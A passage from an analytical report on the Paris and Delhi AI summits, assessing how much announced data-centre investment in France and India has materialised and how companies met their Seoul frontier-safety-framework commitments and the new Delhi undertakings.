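On 20 February, the day Vaishnaw gave his $250 billion figure, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance covering chips and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members. Nolan describes India's joining as a significant warming of relations with the United States after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

There is little documented evidence that India's accession to Pax Silica and the American deals were one bargain. Vaishnaw mentioned both at the same press conference, but he presented Pax Silica as important for India's chip industry and for resilient supply chains, and did not credit it with any of the investment.

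The dates do not suggest that joining the alliance brought India the largest American pledges, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon had made theirs two to four months earlier. The American memory-chip maker Micron must also have decided to build its Indian plant before India joined, since commercial production there was due to start on 28 February, eight days after India joined. Neither Adani's filing nor the summit announcements by Google and Microsoft mention the alliance.

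A looser connection is more plausible. Yotta, TCS and Larsen & Toubro all plan to use American chips, so they depend on US export rules, as Mistral does. This gave India a commercial reason to be on good terms with Washington, and the US government wanted to sell American technology. But neither Vaishnaw's briefing nor the companies' announcements mention any promise of chips in return for joining.

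## Did the summits bring the investment about, and how much has been built?

A summit can lead a company to build a data centre that it would not otherwise have built. It can also speed up a project that would have come later, or only provide an occasion to announce one that was going ahead anyway. Hosts usually talk as if the summit had caused all the investment announced there.

Equinix's data centre at Meudon opened as the Paris summit began, so the company must have committed to building it well before then, and the summit only publicised it. Similarly, Google had announced its hub at Visakhapatnam four months before the Delhi summit.

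The Emirati campus near Paris, by contrast, grew out of an agreement between two presidents. A French state bank is a partner, and the Emirates wanted closer ties with the EU as well as a return on their money. Without French diplomacy, MGX might well have invested elsewhere. But the presidents could have signed the same agreement in another week, so the campus is better evidence that diplomacy causes investment than that summits do.

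SoftBank's plan to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres, announced in May 2026, supports the same distinction. *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026) attributes the plan to personal diplomacy between Macron and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, who met when Macron visited Japan that year. Son often received such requests from company leaders, but an approach from a head of state intrigued him enough to review the idea seriously. He told La Tribune that Macron's personal commitment had impressed him, and that SoftBank had until then invested mainly in the United States, Japan and Asia. Son had good reason to flatter Macron, but a first large investment in a new region is what one would expect if the approach had worked. The persuasion took place before the investment summit where the two men presented the plan.

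### What each side gains from the timing

A host that collects its announcements for one week can present a total much larger than any single project. Macron could compare €109 billion with Stargate, which he couldn't have done with Brookfield's €20 billion alone. Officials who need a list of deals by a fixed date also have a reason to settle questions about land or grid connections that might otherwise take months. A summit may therefore hasten the signing of a deal even if it doesn't speed up construction.

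Companies gain goodwill from these announcements, and small ones also gain credibility. When the cloud company Fluidstack promised France a supercomputer, two French ministers signed the memorandum with its co-founder, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. Few start-ups can show lenders and customers a document like that, and it committed Fluidstack to very little. Governments and companies therefore both have an incentive to announce early and to choose the largest figure they can defend.

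Permanent jobs are a weaker reason for the host's enthusiasm. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cites the research firm Trendeo, which counted €67 billion of data-centre investment in France in 2025 for only 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. SoftBank's first phase would cost €45 billion and employ about 900 people once the sites are running, or €50 million per job. It would also need about 8,600 construction workers, and those jobs would come sooner, when the politician who announced them may still be in office.

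### What France and India offered

The dates of the inducements help to separate the effect of the summits from the effect of policy in general.

| Inducement | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced electricity tax for French data centres | 2018, with a further cut in the 2026 budget | Began seven years before the Paris summit |
| Fast-track connections to the French grid | 2024 | Before the Paris summit |
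| Land owned by the French state electricity company EDF | February 2025, with bidding from 3 March | Announced at the Paris summit |
| 63 French sites identified as suitable for data centres | Total published in January 2026 | After the Paris summit |
| French law allowing data centres to become "projects of major national interest" | April 2026 | Fourteen months after the Paris summit |
| Indian tax holiday for foreign cloud companies | 1 February 2026 | Two weeks before the Delhi summit |

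A former member of a French environmental commission told Lahaye that the electricity tax cut had made data centres more numerous and much larger. Most projects the commission saw in 2020 were around 80 MW, while those in 2025 were about 250 MW. AI would have made projects larger anyway, so the tax cut probably explains only part of the increase. Investors could claim the tax cut without taking part in a summit.

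The same applies to nuclear power, France's main attraction for companies that want a lot of low-carbon electricity. The reactors had been running for decades, but France could change how quickly a new site got access to their electricity.

EDF's offer of land is the inducement most closely connected to the Paris summit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company offered four of its industrial sites, with about 2 GW of available power in total, and said that their existing grid connections would shorten a project by several years. One of the sites was a former power station at Montereau, south-east of Paris. EDF later entered exclusive negotiations with OpCore, a joint venture between Iliad and the investment firm InfraVia, over a data centre there costing about €4 billion. Iliad was already expanding its data centres, so the summit did not make it an investor. But if EDF's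 estimate is right, the offer could bring this project forward by years, which would make it one of the best examples of a summit speeding up investment. EDF launched a further call for bids in July 2026, for a site at Creys-Mépieu in south-eastern France.

In India's budget, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use data centres in India to sell cloud services worldwide. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. If the data centre belongs to a related company, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15% on its costs, which avoids a dispute over how much of the group's profit India may tax.

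The tax holiday cannot have caused the pledges that Google, Microsoft and Amazon made between October and December 2025, unless the companies already expected it. It may have encouraged Reliance and Adani, who announced their plans less than three weeks after the speech. A foreign cloud company gets the exemption only if it uses data centres in India, and the two conglomerates want to own those data centres.

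### The boom outside the summits

Roland Berger's *The global build-out race* (2026) projected that capital spending by the hyperscalers would approach $750 billion, or about €645 billion, in 2026. If investors spread the €109 billion they promised in Paris over five years, they would spend about €22 billion a year, or roughly 3% of the hyperscalers' total. France also accounts for about 3% of the world economy. The comparison is crude, because most of the money promised in Paris comes from investors other than hyperscalers, but it suggests that a rich country with spare electricity might have attracted a similar amount without a summit.

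Other projects in France support this view. In 2025 the American company CloudHQ opened a 120 MW data centre at Lisses, south of Paris, which Lahaye calls the largest in the country. Google is considering a 500 MW site near Châteauroux, and Microsoft plans one in Alsace. None of these companies appeared on the Reuters list of investors from the Paris summit.

The boom also makes it easier for investors to leave, as France found out with Fluidstack.

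### Fluidstack leaves and SoftBank takes the site

Fluidstack's plan had the most ambitious timeline of the Paris plans. It promised a 1 GW site that would start operating in 2026 and hold nearly 500,000 chips in its first phase, according to DatacenterDynamics. The company managed just over 100,000 chips at the time. At the price Mistral paid a year later, Fluidstack's initial €10 billion would have bought about 190,000 chips, with no money left for a building.

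In November 2025 Fluidstack (2025) announced a $50 billion deal to build data centres in New York and Texas, with Anthropic as the customer. The deal was worth more than four times the French investment. By March 2026 Fluidstack had dropped the French project, at Bosquel in northern France, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It also withdrew from a second project with Mistral and Eclairion, south of Paris. Baxtel's *Fluidstack* notes that construction at Bosquel had not begun.

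About 9% of the Paris total therefore disappeared within fourteen months. The French grid operator, RTE, had already put the Bosquel site on its list for fast connections, and the local authority reopened the bidding. Within three months the site had a new developer, a joint venture between SoftBank, the majority owner, and the French cloud company Sesterce, according to StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026). The new plan is also for 1 GW.

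A second company wanted the site soon after the first one left, which is fairly strong evidence that prepared land and power attract investors. The Paris summit gave Bosquel publicity, but the pledge made there did not produce a data centre. Adding Fluidstack's €10 billion to SoftBank's money for the same site counts one campus twice.

### Fouju is on schedule

The Emirati campus has made the most visible progress of the very large French projects. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia plan to build it at Fouju, a village of 639 people south-east of Paris. The site covers about 70 hectares and would hold a dozen data centres connected to two 400-kilovolt power lines, according to France's national commission for public debate (CNDP, 2026).

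Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026) gives the local authority's record of the steps so far:

- Public consultation ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025.
- The developers signed a grid contract with RTE on 26 January 2026.
- A formal public inquiry ran from 30 April to 30 May.
- The prefect granted environmental permits on 29 July.
- The developers obtained a building permit for the first phase on 28 August, with work due to start in September.

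The first three data centres, a training building and an electrical substation are due to open in early 2028. This matches the partners' May 2025 plan to start work in the second half of 2026 and open by 2028 (École Polytechnique, 2025). The same calendar labels the first phase of construction "2027–2028". Archaeologists are digging on 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026, so the first months of work may be mostly preparation.

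RTE agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The 700 MW is half of the 1.4 GW that the partners want by 2030. In June 2026 Mistral, one of the campus's owners, became its first customer by reserving up to 200 MW, which would take up most of the first connection. That gives the project some early demand, but outside customers have yet to show that they want the rest.

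The construction contracts are still small compared with the plan. The French builder Eiffage announced in *Campus AI enters the implementation phase* (2026) that it had won a contract worth over €120 million for roads, networks and other shared infrastructure. That is about 1.4% of the €8.5 billion first phase.

If the first phase uses all 240 MW, it will cost about €35 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the full 1.4 GW would cost almost exactly €50 billion, the most the Emirates said they might invest. The maximum therefore seems to cover the entire campus, and the partners will probably approach it only if they build every phase.

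Gulf Today (2026) reported in June that the joint venture would soon choose a second French site and wanted to reach 3 GW across the country. At that point it did not yet have a building permit for Fouju.

### Brookfield raises its pledge before building at Cambrai

In June 2026 a directory page, Data Center Map's *DATA4 Cambrai*, still listed Brookfield's main site, a former air base at Cambrai, as "planned".

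That same month Brookfield raised its French pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion. The new total covers Cambrai and a second campus nearby at Escaudain, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Brookfield Increases French Data Center Investment by €10 Billion*. Data4 (2026) confirmed the €5 billion Escaudain project on 12 June, after six months of feasibility studies. It will have four data centres and 700 MW of capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*.

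If Cambrai reaches its full size, the two campuses together would cost around €15 billion, the maximum for data centres in Brookfield's original €20 billion pledge. In late 2025, before the increase, Data4 had won the right to develop Escaudain. Brookfield may have other projects in mind for the extra €10 billion, but it could have built both campuses it named without raising its pledge.

The position of the main French sites in late 2026 was as follows.

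| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Cost | Stage reached | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | 1.4 GW | €8.5 billion for the first phase | Grid contract and first-phase permits; work due from September 2026 | Early 2028 for the first phase |
| Cambrai | Brookfield, through Data4 | Up to 1 GW | Over €10 billion at full size | Listed as planned in June 2026 | None given |
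| Escaudain | Brookfield, through Data4 | 700 MW | €5 billion | Feasibility studies complete | 2030 |
| Bosquel | SoftBank and Sesterce, replacing Fluidstack | 1 GW | Part of SoftBank's €45 billion | Developer chosen | By 2031 |
| Montereau | OpCore | Several hundred MW | About €4 billion | Exclusive negotiations with EDF announced | None given |

Baxtel's *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* gives 2030 as the date for Escaudain if the project goes ahead. Mistral's own site in Essonne is much smaller but further along than any of these.

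### What was in the €93 billion at Choose France 2026?

France repeated the Paris method on a larger scale at its annual investment summit, which opened at Versailles on 1 June 2026. The government announced 71 foreign projects worth €93 billion, more than double the previous year's record. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists sixteen of the pledges, enough to work out roughly how the government reached its total.

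SoftBank Group (2026) promised up to €75 billion for 5 GW, including a first phase of €45 billion for 3.1 GW by 2031. The government seems to have counted only the €45 billion. The sixteen pledges add up to about €88 billion if SoftBank is counted at that figure and Brookfield at only its new €10 billion, which leaves €5 billion of the government's total for the other 55 projects. With SoftBank at €75 billion, the sixteen pledges alone would come to €118 billion.

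Nachez points out in *Choose France 2026* that €20 billion of Brookfield's €30 billion dated from the Paris summit. But the government's €93 billion total cannot include that money in full unless some other large pledge was counted at much less than its stated value, because the sixteen items would otherwise add up to €108 billion. Nachez also describes the €93 billion as a total of maximum scenarios, but those come to at least €138 billion, so the official total was more conservative this time than the individual headlines.

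Journalists' totals could be higher than the government's. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives a higher total for AI and data centres alone than the government gave for all industries combined. Counting all €75 billion from SoftBank produces roughly Chang's total.

SoftBank's announcement did not show that it had a contract, approved financing or building work under way for the full €45 billion, so Nachez is too generous in calling it a "firm" contractual commitment. At Bouchain, one of the three sites in the first phase, EDF had chosen SoftBank only as preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre. At Bosquel, the local authority had selected SoftBank's joint venture, but construction had not started. The other €30 billion is even less certain because, according to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*, it depends on SoftBank first completing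 the 3.1 GW.

The pledges also buy different things, as the cost per gigawatt shows.

| Project | Cost | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, first phase | €8.5 billion | 240 MW | €35 billion |
| Nebius, at Béthune | Over €8 billion | 240 MW | €33 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | €10 billion |
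| Data4, at Escaudain | €5 billion | 700 MW | €7 billion |

Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, has to buy chips, while Data4's tenants supply their own. SoftBank's figure is much closer to Data4's, so SoftBank's tenants would probably have to buy most of the chips. At the price Mistral paid, the chips for 3.1 GW would cost them about €80 billion. SoftBank therefore needs very large customers as well as its own money.

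### India's projects after Delhi

Reliance had begun building at Jamnagar before Mukesh Ambani spoke at the Delhi summit, so the summit did not cause the project. In June, Meta agreed to lease 168 MW from Reliance, compared with the 120 MW Ambani had promised for 2026. The leased capacity is one of the few parts of the Delhi total that a customer has contracted to pay for.

At Morgan Stanley's estimate of building costs, 168 MW would use only about 2% of Reliance's pledge. The lease is also weak evidence of the summit's influence, since Meta and Reliance were already partners.

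Google's spending at Visakhapatnam runs to 2030, so the hub would be at an early stage in late 2026 even if everything had gone to plan. An earlier round of Indian diplomacy may have helped bring the hub about, but other countries were also competing for hyperscalers' money, and Google needed capacity somewhere in Asia.

OpenAI's agreement with Tata is more plausibly a result of the summit, since the companies announced it there and it concerned capacity that Tata had yet to build. OpenAI would start with 100 MW, the more useful figure for judging progress, with an option to grow to 1 GW. However, OpenAI had many users in India and was seeking computing power worldwide, so the summit may only have brought the signing forward by a few weeks.

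### How many pledges become data centres?

The closest figure to a completion rate for the Paris summit comes from the French government, which has an interest in reporting a high one. In January 2026 the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique said that more than 75% of the 13 developers with announced projects (at least ten) had secured a site or were securing one. Lahaye cites a report in La Tribune that the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion within ten months.

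The projects look less advanced when measured by electricity. The ministry said developers were seeking 28.6 GW, of which 5.8 GW, or 20%, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. These figures cover more projects than the Paris list, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. But a grid commitment is a much better sign of a real project than negotiations over land.

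Even a project with a site may not be built. The local authority had chosen Fluidstack at Bosquel, but the company withdrew within two months of the ministry's announcement. If La Tribune's €90 billion included Fluidstack, the figure should now be about €80 billion.

Much less has been finished. Equinix's building at Meudon cost €350 million, and Mistral borrowed €722 million for its chips. Together these come to about 1% of the €109 billion. The real share is higher because Amazon, Digital Realty and Iliad were all spending on existing programmes. But the largest Paris pledges had produced permits, studies and contracts rather than working data centres. This is roughly what one would expect after 22 months. Fouju can be fairly judged in 2028, and SoftBank's first phase in 2031.

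The government's 2 March list for the Delhi summit counts promises rather than sites or grid connections. Reliance's plan runs for seven years and Adani's for nine, so it is too early to call either a failure or a success.

### Power, water and neighbours

Chang reports that French officials and investors warned that grid limits and slow approvals could delay the projects announced at Choose France. France has plenty of electricity overall, but existing data centres are concentrated around Paris and Marseille, where they already strain local networks. This is why prepared sites matter, and why several of the new ones are in the north.

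RTE's forecast suggests that many of the plans will be late or never happen. Lahaye reports that RTE expects data centres' share of French electricity use to triple by 2035, to 4%. France uses roughly 450 terawatt-hours a year, so 4% is an average draw of about 2 GW. Fouju and the first phase of SoftBank's plan would together have a capacity of 4.5 GW. Data centres rarely run at full power and national consumption may grow, but these factors don't easily explain so wide a gap. Either RTE will have to raise its forecast, or developers will build much less than they have announced.

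The Fouju project needed a permit under France's rules for projects that affect water, as well as one for industrial sites, and its later phases include a wastewater treatment plant. Residents and courts can use these permit requirements to challenge a project, even one the president has announced.

Opinion in the towns concerned varies, according to Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026). Dunkirk's mayor welcomed SoftBank as part of the city's industrial revival. At Fouju, the local member of parliament, Arnaud Saint-Martin of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected in January 2026. In *Centre de données à Fouju*, he argued that the campus would cover 70 hectares and use more power than any other site in France. He also asked what the country would gain when most components came from abroad.

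The objections about land did not stop the project, and the developers had all their first-phase permits within three months of the public inquiry. The question about components is harder to answer because Nvidia chips make up so much of the cost. Elsewhere, several organisations have gone to court over Amazon's expansion at Wissous, south of Paris, arguing that the company is enlarging the site in stages to avoid stricter rules. The law of April 2026 will make it easier for the largest projects to bypass some planning and environmental rules, which should save developers time but may also lead more opponents to go to court.

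### Who can still pay?

SoftBank's financing looks the most fragile. The first phase of its French plan alone would need about €9 billion a year until 2031. SoftBank has also committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, is a partner in the $500 billion Stargate programme, and has announced a site in Ohio that could cost another $500 billion. Berthelot reports that when SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, some lenders hesitated, and it discussed reducing the loan to as little as $6 billion.

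Much of the industry now relies on this kind of borrowing. Private debt funds had lent about $200 billion to AI companies by early 2026, up from almost nothing in 2015, according to figures from the Bank for International Settlements that Lahaye cites. The total could reach $600 billion by 2030.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made that borrowing harder. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, but lenders are likely to value them more cautiously when shares in listed AI companies fall, which would reduce how much SoftBank can borrow against them.

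Five days after the sell-off, SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data centre project in France, according to 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位*. The status helps shorten the wait for electricity, but SoftBank still has to raise the money.

The Fouju project is less vulnerable if lenders become cautious, because its owners include an Emirati sovereign fund and a French state bank. Reliance can use money from its energy and telecoms businesses, though Morgan Stanley expected it to need more before shares fell. Brookfield and Data4 can protect themselves from losses by waiting for tenants before adding buildings, so the later phases at Cambrai will probably depend on how much computing power customers still want to rent.

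## What did companies promise on safety at Paris and Delhi?

At Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Ten had published one by March, about half of them in the last days before the deadline. Mistral, which Macron was promoting during the week of the summit, had not. A year later in Delhi, developers signed two new commitments, neither of which concerned severe risks.

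### Who met the Seoul deadline?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows the position in March 2025.

| Status | Original sixteen signatories | Joined on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
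| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The four late signatories joined three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025), so 01.AI and MiniMax had little time to write anything. IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI but did not address severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on Samsung devices.

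The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to act. In August 2024, METR could compare frameworks from only three developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI had published its own after the Bletchley summit, so the Seoul promise largely committed these two to what they were already doing.

In the week before the Paris summit, Meta published its safety framework and Google released a second version of its own. Cohere's framework is dated February 2025, and the file name of Amazon's suggests the company finished it on 9 February. METR appears to list the frameworks in order of first publication, which would mean G42 and Microsoft published theirs in the same few days. METR links to an xAI draft dated 20 February, ten days late, though xAI may have posted an earlier version.

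The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog for technology companies, applied a stricter test and found that only six of the original sixteen had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten that had not, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecoms agency, repeats the result and divides the ten into four that complied partly and six that fell short.

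METR's count is higher because METR checked only whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also judged its contents. The Midas Project's grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but several of the published frameworks do lack things the companies had promised at Seoul.

### What did the frameworks commit companies to?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows which frameworks contained the thresholds and stopping conditions that the Seoul text required. In March 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The same six had all three in the December 2025 edition.

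Cohere's framework was furthest from the Seoul commitments. It covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, mainly as risks to business customers. Sara Hooker, then a vice president at Cohere, told an audience at the Paris summit that other companies focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks" (Hersey, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, 2025). Cohere was entitled to think those risks were overstated, but it had promised to publish a framework about severe risks.

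Many of the frameworks also left companies room to change their minds. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained at the summit about phrases such as "we may decide". Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google said it might adopt some measures only if other developers did the same. The Seoul promise did not depend on what competitors did, though Google's condition has a reasonable basis, since one company's caution achieves less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

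Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, and the study assesses what companies wrote down rather than what they do. A fairer yardstick is the 51% a company would score by copying the best practice already found among its peers, but no company came close to that.

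All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measure. According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so the companies fell short of their own standard as well as the nuclear industry's.

### Mistral's missing framework

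Mistral was the most prominent Western company to publish no safety framework. In the week of the deadline, it launched its phone app and announced deals. METR still listed no framework from Mistral in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

Mistral's best defence is to argue that it has never built a frontier model. The Seoul text's definition of "frontier AI" covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and Mistral's models trailed the best American ones in February 2025 and still do. But this argument would excuse Mistral only from applying a framework, not from publishing one. Cohere, G42 and Naver all published frameworks, though they were no closer to the frontier.

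Mistral also has a particular reason to assess risks before release. If a danger emerges later, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Mistral now advertises Large 4's skill at reproducing software vulnerabilities, and most frameworks cover the risk of cyberattacks.

Mistral may have written a safety framework that the public cannot see. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, but they do not have to publish it in full. A confidential framework would help regulators but would not meet the Seoul promise to publish one.

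France put little pressure on Mistral, its national champion. The official programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks at Seoul, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Speakers did discuss the frameworks at the session Hersey attended. But a formal session in which each company presented its framework would have embarrassed Mistral in front of the French president, who was telling people to download the company's app.

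### What was new at Paris?

Companies funded one new safety project at Paris. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among the founding backers of ROOST, a non-profit that launched at the summit with about $27 million for its first four years, some of it from charitable foundations. ROOST develops free tools that help online services find and report child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. The work is useful, but it concerns the safety of websites and their users rather than the severe risks covered at Seoul. ROOST's initial funding equals roughly 0.02% of the €109 billion that Macron announced.

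OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also promised to report by 15 April 2025 on how they manage AI risks, according to Hersey. They would answer standard questions on an online platform that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, launched on 7 February. The questions follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in the Hiroshima AI Process. Reporting is voluntary, but the answers are public and easier to compare than frameworks that each company designs for itself.

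Neither project extended the Seoul commitments. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the Paris summit to make them mandatory. He argued that companies should have to test new systems before release and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*.

### The two Delhi undertakings

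Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven signatories, seven foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). The list may be incomplete, since the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows Vaishnaw calling twelve people to the stage.

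All seven foreign companies had signed at Seoul and already published frameworks. Mistral is not among the eleven, even though Mensch spoke at the summit.

According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), the first commitment is for companies to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education. Companies must anonymize the data and combine it into totals and categories, and they can publish it themselves or contribute it to an international project.

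The second undertaking is to test how well AI systems work in different languages and cultural settings. Each company chooses which languages to cover, which of its systems to test, and which tools and benchmarks to use. The signatories will also work with local organisations to develop tests for under-represented languages.

The table compares these terms with those agreed at Seoul.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Delhi, February 2026 |
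|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | The main subject | Not covered |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and explains how it chose them | None |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | None |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit | Usage statistics due by the next summit; no date for language testing |
| Disclosure | Framework and how the company applies it, with exceptions for security and trade secrets | Usage statistics; no stated duty to publish test results |
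| Outsiders | Company explains what role, if any, they have in assessing risks | Company works with local organisations on language tests |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Seoul commitments still apply to every company that signed them. The Delhi commitments add nothing on severe risks and put no pressure on the companies that had missed the earlier deadline. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls the new commitments a retreat from Seoul in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Time noted that they did not overtly mention what earlier summits had tried to do about AI risks.

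The second undertaking has some bearing on safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in a language the developer has barely tested. Companies could use their new tests to look for this weakness, but the terms refer to performance and the quality of users' experience, so a company could keep its promise without checking for it.

### What have the signatories delivered?

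The usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so no company is late yet. This first undertaking was easy for some signatories to make, because Anthropic had been publishing such statistics since February 2025 and in September 2025 OpenAI had released a large study of how people use ChatGPT. It asks more of companies that had published less, and a common deadline could make the results easier to compare.

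The second undertaking has no deadline, so it is hard to say that anyone has broken it. Some signatories announced relevant work during the summit. Anthropic said it would develop tests suited to India with three local organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, and Cohere's research arm released open models covering more than 70 languages, according to the Asia Group. Sarvam had an obvious commercial interest in such testing because it had built its models for 22 Indian languages.

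The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through the Hiroshima framework. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. That review should be a better guide to progress than the companies' announcements, though it will still depend on what they choose to report.

In March 2025, six companies had yet to publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul, and none of them had done so by December. Soon after the Delhi summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote that several signatories still had not published one, and that companies' record on transparency and outside testing was uneven.

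Companies that had frameworks kept revising them. By December, xAI had replaced its draft with a final version that included conditions for halting deployment. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, while OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

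It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute examined five frameworks and judged, partly from companies' survey answers, that two were substantially in operation. A third was still being put into practice, and it was unclear how far the other two were in operation.

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, a serious problem when the frameworks are vague.

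### How did people react to the Delhi commitments?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a longstanding campaigner for AI safety, cautiously welcomed the company commitments and the governments' declaration published two days later, praising the existence of each agreement more than its contents. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan, adding that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. He called the declaration "not completely inconsequential", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

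Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, was more critical. He told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. He was right about the company commitments, but his complaint is less fair to the summit as a whole, since one of the twelve documents listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* is on AI and child safety. None of the titles mentions national security or loss of control.

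Company leaders also spoke about AI's dangers in Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away" and suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI as capable as humans across most tasks could arrive within five years. Their companies then signed a document about usage statistics and languages. Since both leaders evidently thought the risks worth discussing, it is reasonable to ask why their companies made no new promises about them at the summit.

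Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, made a similar point at an event on the evening of the announcement. He called the commitments important but said they "do not yet address the hard questions", such as how companies assess risks before deployment, according to New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*.

Others valued the commitments for what they covered. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), call the commitment on language testing the first of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. Partnership on AI, in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, welcomes the emphasis on usage data, which it had long recommended. These are good reasons to want the Delhi commitments, and the Seoul commitments had offered little to people whose languages AI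 handles badly. But companies could have made both Delhi commitments and also renewed their promises on severe risks.

### What did the governments declare?

The government declarations showed the same shift. The Paris declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, commended the AI safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but set no further task for the companies. Critics called it vague and said it ignored existential and national security risks, according to *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025).

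The New Delhi Declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm from a system that nobody has attacked. More importantly, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found no reference in the declaration to frontier AI or its risks, which the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had both addressed. The declaration emphasized sharing the benefits of AI, and the governments also backed retraining for workers and "energy-efficient AI systems".

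Sources disagree about how many governments endorsed the Delhi text:

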